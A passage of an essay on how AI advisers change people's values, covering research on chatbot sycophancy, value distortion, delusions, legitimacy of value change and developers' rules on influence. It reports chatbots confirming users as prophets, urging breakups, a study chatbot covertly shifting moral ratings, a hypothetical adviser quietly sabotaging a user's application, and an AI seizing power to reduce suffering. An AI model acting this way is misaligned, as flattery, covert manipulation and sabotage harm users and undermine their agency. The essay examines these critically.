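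Participants could also read the model's reasons, and some changed their minds. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." The model had inferred from his silence that he didn't care much about it, and its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer.

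One woman rated her care for nature 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2. She still said she cared about nature a lot, but admitted that she did little for it. If values are things people would act on, the model's rating may have been more accurate than hers. Another participant laughed when the model cited a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that they did not care about wealth.

These people revised their descriptions of themselves, which is different from changing what they care about. But a description can be self-fulfilling. Someone who accepts that she has never really cared about nature may stop giving money to protect it. Yun and colleagues did not contact participants again to see whether this kind of change happened. They also had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that a confident but generic description, such as a horoscope, would have persuaded some of the same people.

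If Anna's adviser told her that she had never really wanted the partnership, she might recognise a truth she had been avoiding, or she might find the idea flattering on a bad day. She would probably agree in either case, so we could learn little from her agreement about which had happened.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often people hand such questions over to AI. Claude models read and graded the conversations to protect privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

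The researchers call a value judgment distorted if it does not reflect the person's own values. For example, someone who believes a forest matters might adopt the view that economic needs should come first because a chatbot pressured her without her noticing. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really valued, so they instead graded the potential for distortion, meaning how far users handed their moral judgment over to the AI.

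Suppose Anna asks an AI whether it would be wrong to keep quiet about Martin, the partner who bills clients for work nobody did. If the AI asks what matters most to her and she works towards her own answer, the conversation counts as "none", because she is refining her values. An occasional verdict on a minor question, such as whether it was rude to stop replying to someone after three dates, counts as "mild". Regular requests for verdicts, or a single very confident verdict on a major decision, count as "moderate". A conversation counts as "severe" if the person systematically hands over their moral judgment, for instance by saying they trust the AI's judgment above their own.

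The grades thus separate moral learning from distortion mainly by who does the reasoning, much as supporters of the Socratic assistant would. This has odd results. If Anna accepted a confident verdict that she would still endorse after years of reflection, her conversation would be graded "moderate". If a chatbot merely agreed with a user's cruel opinion, the grade for value judgment would be "none", because the user already held that opinion.

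The grades would also miss quiet influence, so the rates that Sharma and colleagues report cover only open deference. Teng and colleagues' chatbot asked open questions, raised considerations and avoided giving verdicts, so most of its conversations would probably have counted as "none". The same is true of the thinking partners in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort users' value judgments. Severe potential to distort their beliefs about reality was somewhat more common, at about one in 1,300. Moderate cases were more frequent, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, including cases where users let the AI choose their actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In a typical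 case, a user asked who was right in a quarrel with their partner. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended leaving, and users seldom pushed back.

The grading was fairly rough. The model's grade was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a grade that close could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". People also use Claude heavily for programming, so rates could be higher for chatbots that people use mostly for company or advice.

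Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, but no distorted value judgments. In the distorted actions, some users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then came back to say "it wasn't me". However, a user whose values the AI had thoroughly changed would feel no regret, so this method could not detect the change that matters most here.

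In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions each received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average where they showed signs, often regret, of a distorted judgment or action. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less directive answer.

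The ratings matter because AI companies use human feedback in training, and a model that learned only to please users might learn to give more verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring systems companies use for this on 360 invented prompts and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much. In the rated conversations, potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only be because different people were giving feedback.

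### Chatbots that confirm an awakening

In one group of severe cases, users told Claude that they were prophets, shamans, chosen ones or spiritually awakened, and according to the researchers' summaries, Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". In a similar group, users came to see themselves as time-travellers or "Galactic Commanders". Claude rarely invented such claims. More often, a user asked for confirmation, Claude agreed, and the user made a larger claim based on its answer.

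A Buddhist teacher can check a student's claim of awakening against the student's practice and conduct, but a chatbot usually has only the user's own account. Believing that one is a prophet also differs from awakening as most contemplative traditions describe it, because it strengthens the sense of self that awakening is supposed to loosen.

Some of these cases have reached the courts. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. In San Francisco, a man with bipolar disorder is suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over his suicide attempt, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A later article, *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That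 He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026), describes a Californian with very similar allegations, who may be the same man. OpenAI responds that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world (Dunya News, 2026, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*).

Lawsuits present one side's account, and people in manic episodes believed they were Jesus long before chatbots existed. Clinical reports give a fuller picture of individual patients. *You're Not Crazy* (2025), by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged the idea. She had never been psychotic before, but she was taking prescribed stimulants and had gone without sleep. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics, then relapsed three months later after stopping them, restarting the stimulants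 and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Any of these could have contributed, so even a well-documented case can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

Chatbots may also tend towards spiritual talk themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's safety tests, that two copies of the model talking freely to each other nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness. They often went on to cosmic unity, mutual gratitude and spiritual language. Anthropic had not intentionally trained them to do so, and saw the same tendency in other Claude models.

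This suggests that mystical talk can escalate when each speaker builds on what the other said and neither objects. It does not show that Claude draws ordinary users into religion. Most users bring a practical task, and in the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, people with grandiose beliefs usually raised the subject themselves.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots contribute to delusions of awakening. The 0.076% of conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs also includes conspiracy theories, false medical claims and confident guesses about what an ex-boyfriend is thinking. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like these, only some of them about awakening. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, that is about 560,000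 people, many of whom would have been ill anyway.

The cause is equally uncertain. A chatbot might trigger a delusion in a healthy person, prolong one that had already begun, or attract people who are already awake all night with racing thoughts. The patient Pierre and colleagues described and the escalation Sharma and colleagues observed both make it plausible that chatbots prolong existing delusions, but neither study included a comparison group. Researchers could learn more by checking whether hospital admissions for psychosis change after a company makes its model less agreeable.

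A delusion of awakening is mainly a false belief, and a person can act on it without any new values. A devout woman who becomes convinced that she is a prophet may leave her job because she cares about obeying God, as she always has. Sharma and colleagues found users who ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of these users expressed no regret. If such a person recovers, her old priorities may return with her old beliefs, but she may not be able to repair a relationship she ended.

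### From a brief shift to a lasting one

A shift in priorities that fades within minutes can still have lasting effects if someone makes a decision in the meantime. Suppose Anna discusses an offer of partnership with her adviser for ten minutes. She briefly becomes a little more ambitious than usual and accepts by email before the feeling passes. The job gives her new colleagues, longer hours and more power. Since people tend to value what is within reach, over the years she might come to care more about achievement than she would have otherwise. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about how small distortions compound.

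Brief shifts might also add up if they don't disappear completely before the next conversation. Suppose a conversation shifts Anna's score by 0.4 points on a six-point scale, about as much as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and 1% of the shift remains. That remaining 0.004 points would be far too small for an experiment with 200 people to detect. But if the remainders simply added up, daily conversations for a year would move her score by about 1.5 points.

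In practice they probably would not simply add up. Anna may get used to her adviser, argue with it more, or hear the opposite from her friends, and different conversations may push her in different directions. The experiment is compatible with either a large change over a year or none. But it does show that AI can influence priorities without trying to, which makes lasting change more plausible than if there had been no immediate effect.

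To find out whether AI changes people's values, researchers would need to randomly assign people assistants with different leanings, such as one that emphasizes achievement and another that emphasizes the needs of others. After a year, they would take the assistants away, wait a few weeks, and then compare the groups' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and how they spent their time and money. Following heavy users for several years would not settle the question, because values change slowly in adulthood anyway and people choose how much they use AI. AI companies could start with a simpler experiment when they change a model's character, by giving the new version to a random half of their users first and asking volunteers from both halves about their values before and after.

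## When a change of values is legitimate

Suppose a company gave half its users an assistant that emphasised other people's needs, and after a year those users had become more generous. We would know that AI can change people's values, but not whether the company had done anything wrong. Friends, books, jobs and illnesses often change people's values, and hardly anyone objects. Nora Ammann works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann tries to say which changes are acceptable and what that means for AI.

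### Ammann's argument

Ammann assumes that human values are malleable. Some critics reply that a person's ultimate values stay fixed, or should, and that only her ideas about how to serve them change. On this view, Anna always wanted a good life and only stopped looking for it in other people's admiration. But we can infer little about how she will live from an ultimate value vague enough to survive every such change. If AI can change all her more specific values, it can change most of what matters to her and the people around her.

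Ammann also holds that some changes of values are acceptable and others are not, whatever the new values are. Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only after she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members feel the same. Most people think something went wrong in Elsa's case. Since she and Daniel ended up with the same taste, the fault must lie in how she acquired it.

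Ammann calls a change like Daniel's legitimate, borrowing the word from political philosophy. A fairly elected government can govern badly, and a person can likewise acquire a bad value legitimately or have a good one forced on her. Whether a change is legitimate therefore doesn't depend on whether the new values are better, which is difficult to decide because people judge by different standards before and after the change.

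The last premise is that AI increasingly affects which changes happen. The measured effects of short conversations were often brief or hard to interpret, but more capable systems will probably be more persuasive. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. Developers can follow this advice only if someone can explain how Daniel's change of values differs from Elsa's.

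### Who directs the change

Ammann judges a change of values by how self-determined it is. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it, and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after the first dull week. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then exploited her psychological weaknesses to keep control of what happened next. Ammann thinks Finley's case has elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site starts recommending clips about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody used force, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the site recommended clips mainly to make money.

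The criterion is only a starting point, and Ammann wants to test it on parenting and education. A seven-year-old does not choose to go to school and cannot leave, and school changes what she cares about. She looks more like Elsa than Daniel if we consider only her control at the time. But a good school teaches her to read, argue and look things up, and at eighteen she can use these skills to reject much of what her teachers believed. Elsa's cult, by contrast, leaves her less able to question it. The criterion gives a sensible answer about children if it also includes how well people can direct their lives afterwards.

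Religious conversions vary widely. A woman who attends a church for two years, argues with the priest and then asks for baptism is much like Daniel. Saint Paul, according to the Acts of the Apostles, was on his way to arrest Christians when a light from heaven blinded him, and within days he was preaching their faith. He had not looked for this experience and could not have stopped it, but he had a good deal of control over what he made of it. He had years in which to return to his old life, and he kept his new faith even when he was imprisoned for it.

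People can have some control over a change they did not start, provided that what they do and learn still affects it. Nobody decides to fall in love, and a man who tries to stop may fail. But he can avoid the woman, talk to his friends or notice that she is cruel to waiters, and any of these may change how he feels. In the medieval legend, though, Tristan drinks a love potion by mistake, and nothing he learns about Isolde can change his feelings for her.

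A person has no such control over the effects of a brain injury. A stroke can make a calm man irritable overnight. By Ammann's criterion, this change is about as illegitimate as a change can be, which sounds odd because nobody has wronged him. It makes more sense if "illegitimate" means that we have no reason to regard his new irritability as his considered view, so his doctors have a reason to treat it. The same is true if a stroke makes an irritable man gentle, even though his family may welcome the change.

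The freedom to end a conversation is not enough to make a change of values legitimate. The students in Hong Kong whose chatbot secretly pushed their moral ratings up or down could have stopped at any moment, but they had no reason to, because they did not know it was influencing them.

Some critics find the criterion too strict. They compare certain changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. If a traveller and a wiser version of herself would both approve of crossing, they argue, it should not matter that she cannot turn back. Her crossing is fairly easy to defend, since she chose it and knew the risk. Ammann's own example, a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war, is harder. The criterion rules out pressing it, and Ammann accepts this drawback. Nobody knows what a wiser version of a person would approve of, several such versions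 might disagree, and giving up on legitimacy could lead to much worse results than forgoing some good changes.

### Changes that AI imposes or prevents

An AI system can impose a change without anyone intending it. The video site makes money by predicting what Finley will watch. It can predict better by learning Finley's tastes or by narrowing them, because someone who watches only jazz is easy to predict. The engineers may have asked only for accurate predictions. Computer scientists use the term "performative power" for a company's ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithms.

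A change that AI prevents is harder to notice, because nothing happens. Suppose George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. He has always liked chess and history, so it suggests a chess club and a history podcast, and he enjoys both. A friend who knew his tastes less well might have taken him to a pottery class, which he would have hated for a month and then loved. The better the assistant serves his present tastes, the less often he will discover new ones by accident.

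George got what he asked for, so it may seem strange to say that the assistant's makers have harmed him. Ammann argues that a society that systematically kept people from developing new values would be authoritarian, because it would deny them the freedom to shape their own lives. Extending John Stuart Mill's argument for free speech, Ammann adds that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds. This is convincing against a government that bans pottery, but weaker in George's case, because he can take a pottery class whenever he likes. The harm would be more serious if similar assistants chose most people's hobbies, friends and reading, since few people would then meet anyone who had stumbled on something unexpected.

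### How a score can replace a value

Values can also get stuck when people put numbers on them. Ammann draws here on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which a simple, explicit measure replaces the richer value it was supposed to represent.

Tom, who is fifty-five, wants to be healthy. He has never said exactly what he means by this, but it includes climbing stairs without resting, carrying his granddaughter and enjoying long dinners with friends. He buys a watch that gives him a fitness score out of 100, based on his steps, resting heart rate and hours of sleep. His first score is 58.

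At first the score helps. Tom walks to work, goes to bed earlier and finds the stairs easier, and by spring his score reaches 70. But he starts to notice mainly what the watch measures. His weekly swim with an old friend adds no steps, so he replaces it with an hour on a treadmill, which is worth three points. Late dinners cut into his sleep, so he leaves early and eventually stops going. By autumn his score is 84, but his knee is sore and he has fewer friends.

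Normally a sore knee would make Tom reconsider what being healthy involves. People have only a rough idea of what they value, and they refine it by noticing when something is wrong. But Tom now judges his health by his score, which is excellent, so the knee doesn't prompt him to reconsider. This collapse of values is harder to correct than an ordinary mistake about health because it weakens his ability to notice the problem.

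As long as Tom treats the score as evidence of his health, he only has a false belief, which a doctor could correct. If the battery dies halfway through a run and he feels the run no longer counts, he has begun to care about the score for its own sake.

Measures are still useful. The watch might reveal a heart problem that Tom would have ignored, and without grades a school could not easily compare a pupil's work in mathematics with her work in history. The historian Theodore Porter observes that numbers are easy to use across different settings because they leave out what is particular to each. This causes problems when people forget what was left out.

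AI could make such collapses faster and more common. If Tom tells an AI coach to raise his score, it may plan his meals, turn down his dinner invitations and get him to 95. He would then miss the dinners that might have reminded him why he liked them. Ammann's example is a company that uses AI to screen job applications. A human recruiter who reads an unusual application sometimes realises that the company needs a kind of person it had never thought to look for. A system that applies the existing criteria will reject that application more reliably than a recruiter would.

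*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar loss through a chain of institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommender system, then a count of daily users at the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's values together with their reasons for holding them. When a user asks about health, for example, the assistant would find out whether she means vitality and joy or simply a longer life. They acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical, but a coach built this way might have asked Tom about the dinners.

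### Rival tests of legitimacy

Self-determination is hard to measure. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change is simpler, but it can't rule out brainwashing, which produces approval along with the new values. Elsa approves of her change, but so does anyone whom a cult has successfully brainwashed.

Requiring people to approve of a change in their values beforehand avoids this problem but rules out a lot of ordinary growth. A nineteen-year-old drummer in a touring band might be appalled to learn that he will one day prefer evenings at home with a baby. A bigot who is about to lose his prejudice by making friends with his new neighbours does not want to lose it.

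A test of transparency would rule out the secretive chatbot in Hong Kong, but it would allow manipulation that is done openly. A cult can publish its methods and still use them, and many gamblers know exactly how slot machines keep them playing. A test of reversibility would protect people from permanent mistakes, but it would allow a chatbot to make voters favour a candidate on election day if the effect wore off afterwards. It would also count against some of the best changes, such as coming to love one's children, which most parents could not undo if they tried.

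A test of responsiveness to reasons is more promising. It requires that a person's new values depend on relevant considerations, so that she would reconsider the values if those considerations turned out to be false. This explains what is wrong with Tristan's potion. But Daniel came to love jazz by listening to it rather than through argument, so the test has to count experience as a source of reasons. The test also handles selective honesty poorly, since a skilful lawyer can win over a jury with good reasons that all favour one side.

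Imagine an AI system designs a treatment that makes people more compassionate by strengthening the brain's response to other people's distress. It takes six weekly doses. People who stop early go back to how they were, but after the sixth dose the effect is permanent. Nearly everyone who finishes is glad they did. Clara, a nurse who has tried for years to be more patient, asks for the treatment. Victor, a prisoner with no wish to become kinder, accepts it in return for early release. Officials secretly give it to a whole town in the drinking water.

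| Test | Clara | Victor | The town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Approval beforehand | Legitimate | Illegitimate, as he wants only the release | Illegitimate, as nobody agreed |
| Transparency | Legitimate | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
| Reversibility | Illegitimate after the sixth dose | Illegitimate after the sixth dose | Illegitimate after the sixth dose |
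| Responsiveness to reasons | Unclear | Illegitimate, as his reasons concern prison and not compassion | Illegitimate |
| Self-determination | Mostly legitimate | Doubtful, as he can refuse only by staying in prison | Illegitimate |

The test of approval afterwards does not rule out even the secret dosing of a town, and the test of reversibility gives the same result for Clara as for the townspeople. The test of self-determination ranks the three cases as most people would. The test of approval beforehand also gives good results for them, but it would still count the drummer's growing up as illegitimate.

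Whether Clara's change responds to reasons depends on what the treatment does to her judgment. Suppose a patient begs her for more morphine, and she sees from his chart that another dose could kill him. If she can still refuse, the treatment may have helped her notice distress she used to overlook. If she gives in to whichever patient seems most distressed, it has replaced her judgment with a reflex. Researchers could test for this in volunteers before anyone received the sixth dose.

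Anna agreed to a treatment to quiet her anxious self-talk, and it may also have removed some of her ambition. She knew she was taking it and could have stopped, but she had not agreed to a change in her aims. Her doctors could have made the change more legitimate by warning her that this might happen and by asking at each visit what she wanted from life as well as how she was sleeping.

### What AI developers have written

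Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models should influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, offers a rule of thumb about manipulation. Under this rule, it is a "red flag" if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if she found out. The rule combines transparency with a guess about what the person would approve of, and the Hong Kong chatbot clearly fails it.

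The rule covers attempts to influence people, but not unintended influence. For example, the models acting as neutral thinking partners briefly shifted people's priorities, but there was no hidden aim to disclose.

Askell and Carlsmith also want AI to help people be "smarter and saner" and see more wisely "by their own lights". This makes a person's own standards decisive, but it does not settle whether those are her present standards or the ones she would have after long reflection. By her present standards, Elsa sees the value of jazz perfectly well. Askell and Carlsmith accept that people will rely on AI for information and advice, as they rely on doctors and encyclopedias, and consider this healthy if people's trust depends on how reliable the AI really is.

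OpenAI began with a stricter default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind". It appeared in the 2024 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*. Taken literally, this default would stop a model from correcting a conspiracy theory. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI instead wanted models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them "with an agenda".

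In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that she could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The same principle would rule out pressing the button for peace on the grounds that everyone would approve after enough thought.

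Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little in hard cases. The treatment of memory could produce some of these. OpenAI wants its models to use past conversations to work out what people want. This makes them more helpful, but an adviser that remembers Anna's ambitions at forty might still serve them when she is fifty. In the new text, OpenAI also warns against overgeneralising from a user's history, which should make the adviser less likely to hold her to her old values.

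Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Developers have since replaced both models, but OpenAI admits that its current ones "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

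### Whether AI should encourage people to be good

Some philosophers want AI to do more than avoid manipulation. In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill (2026) argue that AI should have "prosocial drives". These would lead it to take actions that benefit people other than the user, even if that made it slightly less helpful to the user. They give the human examples of a lorry driver who stops to help at a car crash although it will make him late, and a delivery driver who knocks to check on an elderly resident who has not collected her post for days. They do not want AI that pursues its own idea of the good in everything it does.

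Much of this doesn't involve changing anyone's values. A delivery system that reports the uncollected post, for example, leaves everybody's aims as they were. A harder question is whether AI should nudge its users to become better people, which MacAskill discussed with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in February 2026. MacAskill favours something between an AI that simply obeys and one that promotes a particular moral view. Such an AI might encourage users to reflect on their values and consider the effects on others, and sometimes nudge them towards what they would prefer on reflection.

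Wiblin objected that the prospect gives many people "the creeps". They might tolerate it from a company whose values they shared, but otherwise they would wonder how the AI was subtly changing its answers to push them around. This is a worry about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good without their agreement.

Suppose Anna asks her AI adviser to help with her partnership application, and wants to mention the big case that Martin gave her. The adviser could remark that Martin's clients are paying for hours nobody worked, and then write the application as she asked. Or it could keep quiet and write a slightly weaker application, so that she fails to become a partner and has less to lose by reporting him. The remark gives her a reason she can accept, answer or ignore, whereas the sabotage takes the decision away from her. The remark also isn't paternalistic, because its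 purpose is to protect the clients.

Forethought's *AI for decision advice* recommends that AI openly raise an important ethical consideration that someone has missed, without pressing her to act on it. The paper says that leading models did this too rarely, but also that an AI that did it too often would be annoying or seem to have an agenda.

Davidson and MacAskill suggest that companies should instil only uncontroversial drives and be highly transparent about them. Most people would probably want Anna's adviser to mention the clients, but they would disagree about whether it should mention the lamb when she asks for a roast lamb recipe. A company could let a majority of its users decide, but majorities have often found it uncontroversial to ignore the interests of a minority.

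Scale is a further difficulty. A friend who urges Anna to be kinder is only one of many people who influence her, and another friend may tell her to look after herself. A popular model could give hundreds of millions of people the same nudge, chosen by a small number of employees. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives a related reason for not wanting its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It says that training models to decide which instructions to obey for the good of society would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Customers who dislike the nudges could switch to another company. Being able to switch protects their freedom but limits how much good a single company could do this way.

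Prosocial drives might also make AI more dangerous. An AI that aims to reduce suffering everywhere could have a reason to seize power, since power would help it achieve that goal. Davidson and MacAskill therefore prefer virtues and rules of thumb that depend on the situation, such as a readiness to help when someone nearby is hurt.

Their opponents cannot simply demand neutral AI, because even the neutral thinking partners shifted people's priorities. Any company that trains a popular adviser will probably influence its users. That is a good reason to measure the influence and publish the findings, but it does not entitle companies to make people better without asking them.

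Letting users set how much their adviser challenges them would respect self-determination more. According to Constantin, most of OpenAI's rules are already defaults that users and developers can change. Anna could ask her adviser to raise ethical problems about her work but not about what she eats for dinner. The people who most need to be challenged might well switch the challenges off, but they would at least know they had done so.

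## How to choose when the choice will change your values

A change of values can be legitimate and still be a mistake. Suppose a doctor offers Anna, at forty, a single treatment meant to bring about awakening. It would end most of her fear and weaken her sense of being a separate self, and it would probably also end her wish to become a partner. The doctor explains all this honestly, and Anna is free to refuse. But she would normally decide based on what she cares about, and the treatment would change what she cares about.

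### What Anna cannot know beforehand

According to decision theory, people should list the possible results of each option, multiply each result's value by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Anna could do this roughly for two job offers. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that for some choices people lack the values they need for this calculation. An experience is epistemically transformative, in Paul's terms, if people can learn what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which is usually both.

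Paul explains this lack with a thought experiment borrowed from Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, so she cannot assign a value to leaving the room. Anna could likewise read every study of awakening and still not know how much she would like it.

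Some rules for deciding in ignorance, such as choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, don't require probabilities. Paul replies that they still require the chooser to know how good or bad each result would be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible results, but she doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be.

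The argument applies only to people who choose based on what an experience will be like. If Australia paid tourists a large sum to try Vegemite, they could rationally do it for the money. A man whose depression has resisted every drug could accept Anna's treatment to escape a misery he knows well. Anna has less to escape, because her life is tolerable. Still, Paul warns that the unknown part of a big decision may outweigh everything else.

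*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough for people to estimate their value. Sometimes, after a long swim, Anna's self-talk has stopped and she has wanted nothing. Those times may give her some idea of what awakening is like, but she can't tell how close the resemblance is.

### Testimony and AI predictions

Anna could ask people who have had the treatment how much they value it, even though they can't convey what it is like. Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that this is the information she needs, because she can treat how much she will value it herself as one more unknown. In his invented figures for parenthood, 10% of parents value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no reason to think herself unusual would expect a value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8.

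Paul has two complaints about this method. The first, as *Transformative Decision* (2018) explains, is that data on large groups do not show how a particular person will respond. The second is that someone who chose this way would give up her own perspective and face a future "determined by Big Data". Pettigrew replies to the second that Anna would be handing over her judgment if she adopted the majority's moral views, but not if she used other patients' reports as evidence of how she would react, because she would still be trying to find out about herself.

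The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different worry, that the statistics may be a poor guide to Anna's own chances. About 0.7% of living people will die within a year, but the chance for a healthy man of 35 is much lower. Anna may differ just as much from the average patient. Pettigrew points out that a doctor who prescribes a drug with a 98% success rate has the same difficulty, so the problem is not unique to transformative experiences.

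AI could reduce this difficulty by finding earlier patients who resembled Anna closely. Paul allows an exception if a perfect physical duplicate of the person has the experience first and reports how to value it, but dismisses the case as science fiction. A system with detailed records of thousands of patients and ten years of Anna's conversations would be a step towards such a duplicate. Present systems are far from it. The language model that inferred people's values from a month of chats often misjudged even the values they already had.

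Even a perfect prediction of how you would feel after a choice would not settle whether to make it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that, if she conceives now, will very probably cause her child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and will not wish she had waited for a different one. An AI could truthfully tell her that she would be glad, but her gladness would come from an attachment that the choice itself had created, and it seems clear that she should wait.

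Even if Anna can predict how satisfied her later self would be with the treatment, she still has to decide whether to rely on that self's judgment or that of her present self. The philosopher Krister Bykvist separates the question of whose judgment to use from the problem of imagining a new experience.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own answer, in the book *Transformative Experience* (2014), is that Anna should ask whether she wants to discover what being awakened is like and who she would become, instead of guessing whether she would enjoy it. She can answer that question with the values she has now. She can rationally accept if she is curious enough, or refuse if she prefers the life she knows.

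This is a good description of why some people emigrate or have children. However, Anna could also discover what it is like to go blind or join a cult, and she cannot tell from curiosity alone which discoveries are worth making. To compare them, she needs some idea of how good or bad each would be, which she lacked in the first place.

Anna could also satisfy her curiosity without committing to a permanent change. If the treatment wore off after a week, she could try it and then decide. The trial would give her much of the missing information, but it might also change what she wanted, so she might already have some of the new values when she came back for the permanent version.

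### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew came to the subject after struggling for years over whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person facing a choice that may change her values should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values, and decide as a fair committee would. Each self scores every outcome, and the person takes a weighted average of the scores. For probabilities she uses her present beliefs, because all her selves want true beliefs and her present ones are already her best estimate. Her selves have no such shared aim for their values, so a self whose scores she ignored would have a complaint.

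Suppose Anna's present self and the self she would have after treatment score the two lives as follows.

| | Ambitious life | Tranquil life |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 8 | 3 |
| Values after treatment | 4 | 9 |

If we ignore past selves and give the later self a weight of *w*, the present self gets 1 − *w*. The treatment then scores 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, and refusing it scores 8(1 − *w*) + 4*w*. These simplify to 3 + 6*w* and 8 − 4*w*, so the treatment wins when *w* is above 0.5. Each self favors a different option by five points, so the option favored by the self with more weight wins.

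This calculation counts the later self's values even if Anna refuses the treatment and that self never exists. Pettigrew's own rule counts only the selves that exist in the outcome being scored. If Anna refuses, she keeps her present values and the ambitious life scores 8 throughout. The treatment then scores higher only when 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* is greater than 8, so *w* has to be above 5/6. Pettigrew's rule seems fairer, since an awakened Anna who never exists cannot complain, but it also makes the treatment much harder to justify.

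The rule sometimes favours changing one's values. Pettigrew's character Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She scores police work at 3 now, but the job would make her more conformist, and she would then score it at 10. Conservation work would not change her values, and she scores it at 5. The rule favours the police job if her later self's scores get more than 2/7 of the weight. Aneri gains far more by changing than Anna, whose later self would rate tranquillity only one point higher than Anna now rates ambition.

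It is hard to say how much weight each self should get. If every year of life counts equally, and Anna has forty years left but will hold her present values for only one of them, her later self gets 39/40 of the weight and she should clearly take the treatment. On this view, almost any permanent change that people end up liking more than their old life is worth making. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggests a reason to count the later self less. He argues that what matters in a person's survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, and that these ties vary in strength. If Anna should care less about a self to whom she has weaker ties, then the more profound her awakening is, the less her happiness afterwards would count in its favour.

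### Whether the scores can be compared

These calculations also assume that a 9 from the later self means more than an 8 from the present one. Economists often deny that such comparisons make sense between different people, and the philosopher R. A. Briggs has raised the same doubt about different selves of one person.

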